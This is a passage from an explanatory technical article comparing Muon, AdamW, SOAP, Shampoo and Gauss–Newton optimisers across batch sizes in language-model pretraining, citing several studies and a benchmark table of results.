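A constant ratio would mean that Muon is better by the same percentage at every batch size, not that it is especially suited to large batches. The ratio generally rose with batch size for the easier targets, which a run reaches early. For the harder targets, Shah and colleagues claim only that it did not fall as batch size grew. The evidence for a particular advantage at large batch is therefore stronger early in training than near the end. Even with a constant ratio, though, Muon saves more tokens once the batch is large enough that both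 optimisers need more tokens to reach the same loss.

Estimates of the critical batch size can miss this difference. For a target loss of 3.25 on web text, AdamW and Muon both needed the fewest tokens at a batch size of 3.5 million tokens. Above that size, AdamW's token use rose much faster than Muon's.

Shah and colleagues tuned both optimisers on the smallest model, checked the settings on the 500-million-parameter model and ran a smaller sweep across batch sizes on the 1-billion-parameter model. This is better than comparing the optimisers at a single batch size, but less thorough than retuning every setting at each batch size.

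Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found a similar lead in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a benchmark that carefully tuned each of ten optimisers. The fastest methods, including Muon and SOAP, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Dang and colleagues point out that the benchmark did not test whether rankings hold across batch sizes.

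### The cost of a Muon step

Muon's relative computational overhead shrinks as the batch grows, an advantage unrelated to gradient noise. This is because the work in the Newton–Schulz iteration depends on the size of the matrix, not on the number of tokens in the batch. For a matrix whose smaller dimension is $m$, five iterations increase the arithmetic of the forward and backward pass through that matrix by a fraction of at most about $5m/B$, where $B$ is the batch size in tokens. At $m=4{,}096$, this is 2% for a batch of 1 million tokens and 0.06% for K2-Horizon's batch of 33.6 million.

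These figures assume that the GPUs divide the work. If each GPU repeats it, the relevant $B$ is the number of tokens on that GPU. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) puts the typical overhead at around 10–20% for this reason, which would cancel most or all of the time that Muon saves by needing 10–15% fewer tokens. Putting more tokens on each GPU therefore makes Muon more worthwhile, even if the percentage of tokens it saves stays the same.

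### A lead that narrowed

Sato and colleagues got results less favourable to Muon when they trained a 320-million-parameter Llama model on C4. Muon generally needed fewer steps and less data than AdamW to reach the target training loss, particularly at small and moderate batch sizes. At the largest batch sizes, Muon needed more data than it had at smaller ones, and the gap between it and AdamW narrowed.

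The range of batch sizes does not explain the difference. A batch of 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens each holds 8.4 million tokens, well within the range Shah and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that Muon updated only 127 million of the 320 million weights. AdamW updated the rest, so any trouble AdamW has with large batches would also affect the Muon runs.

Short runs may also have contributed. In a related test that stopped once the gradient was small enough, the most efficient Muon run used 130,000 sequences, or about 0.27 billion tokens. At a batch size of 4,096 sequences, that is about 32 steps. Shah and colleagues trained their 500-million-parameter models on 25 billion tokens. Since the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text, a batch can be reasonable for the longer run and far too large for the shorter one.

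Sato and colleagues also varied Muon's momentum constant, and their results show why a larger critical batch size isn't always better. With a momentum constant of 0.95, Muon used the least data at 32 sequences per batch. With 0.80, the most efficient batch was four times as large, but the run needed three times as much data.

### Batches of up to 100 million tokens

Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ran the largest comparison so far. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, they trained mixture-of-experts models of up to 72 billion weights with batches of 25 million to 100 million tokens. They report that AdamW got worse as the batch grew, while Muon and SOAP remained stable and efficient.

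The benchmark scores are more mixed. The table compares AdamW at the standard batch size with Muon at larger ones. The coding and maths figures are averages over several tests, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Model | Tokens | Optimiser and batch size | MMLU | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion weights | 3 trillion | AdamW, 25 million | 73.4 | 62.2 | 79.7 |
| 30 billion weights | 3 trillion | Muon, 50 million | 74.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 |
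| 30 billion weights | 3 trillion | Muon, 75 million | 74.0 | 61.9 | 81.5 |
| 72 billion weights | 1 trillion | AdamW, 25 million | 74.6 | 59.0 | 84.0 |
| 72 billion weights | 1 trillion | Muon, 50 million | 74.9 | 63.5 | 80.8 |

Muon with two or three times AdamW's batch size roughly matches or outperforms it, except in maths on the larger model. That would be valuable to a developer with enough GPUs. But in the larger-batch runs, the batch size started small and grew early in training, while the AdamW baseline used a fixed batch size, so this schedule may explain part of Muon's success.

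The claim that AdamW gets worse is less secure. Khona and colleagues matched the typical update size across optimisers and used the square-root rule for larger batches, rather than tuning the learning rate for each optimiser and batch size. That rule failed in some of the language experiments described earlier, and an untuned Adam baseline can mislead, as LAMB's history shows. Khona and colleagues' explanation, that AdamW's squared-gradient average leads to poorly chosen step sizes when there is little noise, is only a hypothesis.

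Such batches are also less extreme than they sound, because these models send each token to only a few experts. In the 30-billion-weight model, each token passes through 6 of 128 experts, so each expert processes on average 4.7% of the batch, or about 1.2 million of 25 million tokens. Experts often hold more than 90% of the weights in such models. Only the shared parts, such as attention, process the full batch.

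### Shampoo, SOAP and the second-order limit

Muon is a simple relative of Shampoo, an older optimiser that estimates how gradients vary across the rows and columns of a matrix. Shampoo keeps running averages $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$, where $G$ is now the matrix of gradients for one layer, and uses the update

$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}.$$

Without averaging, this is exactly $UV^\top$, Muon's update without momentum. SOAP uses the same averages to find better axes for each matrix and runs Adam along those axes. Both need considerably more memory than Adam.

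More detailed estimates of curvature do not always help more at larger batch sizes. In the comparison by Dang and colleagues described earlier, SOAP's loss was up to 0.012 lower than Shampoo's at the smaller batch sizes but 0.021 higher at 2 million tokens. The ranking of Muon and Shampoo also reversed between 512,000 and 2 million tokens, but their losses differed by less than 0.004 at both sizes.

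Dang and colleagues also proved that the best optimiser can change with batch size even under perfect tuning. They compared SGD with Newton's method, the fully preconditioned optimiser in the noisy quadratic model. Their example has one sharply curved direction without noise and one flat, noisy direction. With one example per batch, SGD does better because Newton's method amplifies the noise. When a single batch uses the whole data budget, the optimiser takes only one step. Newton's method can then get close to the minimum in both directions, while SGD has no single learning rate that suits both.

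SOAP's reference code can also make training unstable at large batch sizes. To save time, it updates the axes only every ten steps or so and leaves the current gradient out of those updates. With 12.5 million tokens per batch, Khona and colleagues saw repeated loss spikes in a model with 621 million weights, and an 8-billion-weight model diverged. They attribute this to outdated axes, since gradients change quickly early in a large-batch run. Updating the axes at every step with the current gradient removed the problem, and a better estimate of the averages made training even more stable. In their large-batch comparison, the improved SOAP slightly outperformed Muon for most of the run.

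All these methods only approximate the curvature. To test how much is lost by approximating, Abreu, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, applied the full Gauss–Newton method to models with up to 150 million weights. This method uses a much more complete estimate of curvature, and it needed 5.4 times fewer steps than strong baselines such as SOAP and Muon. A version that treated each layer separately did nearly as well, so most of the possible gain does not require information about how layers interact. Full Gauss–Newton takes too much compute for normal training, but the result suggests that better optimisers could still substantially cut the number of large-batch steps.
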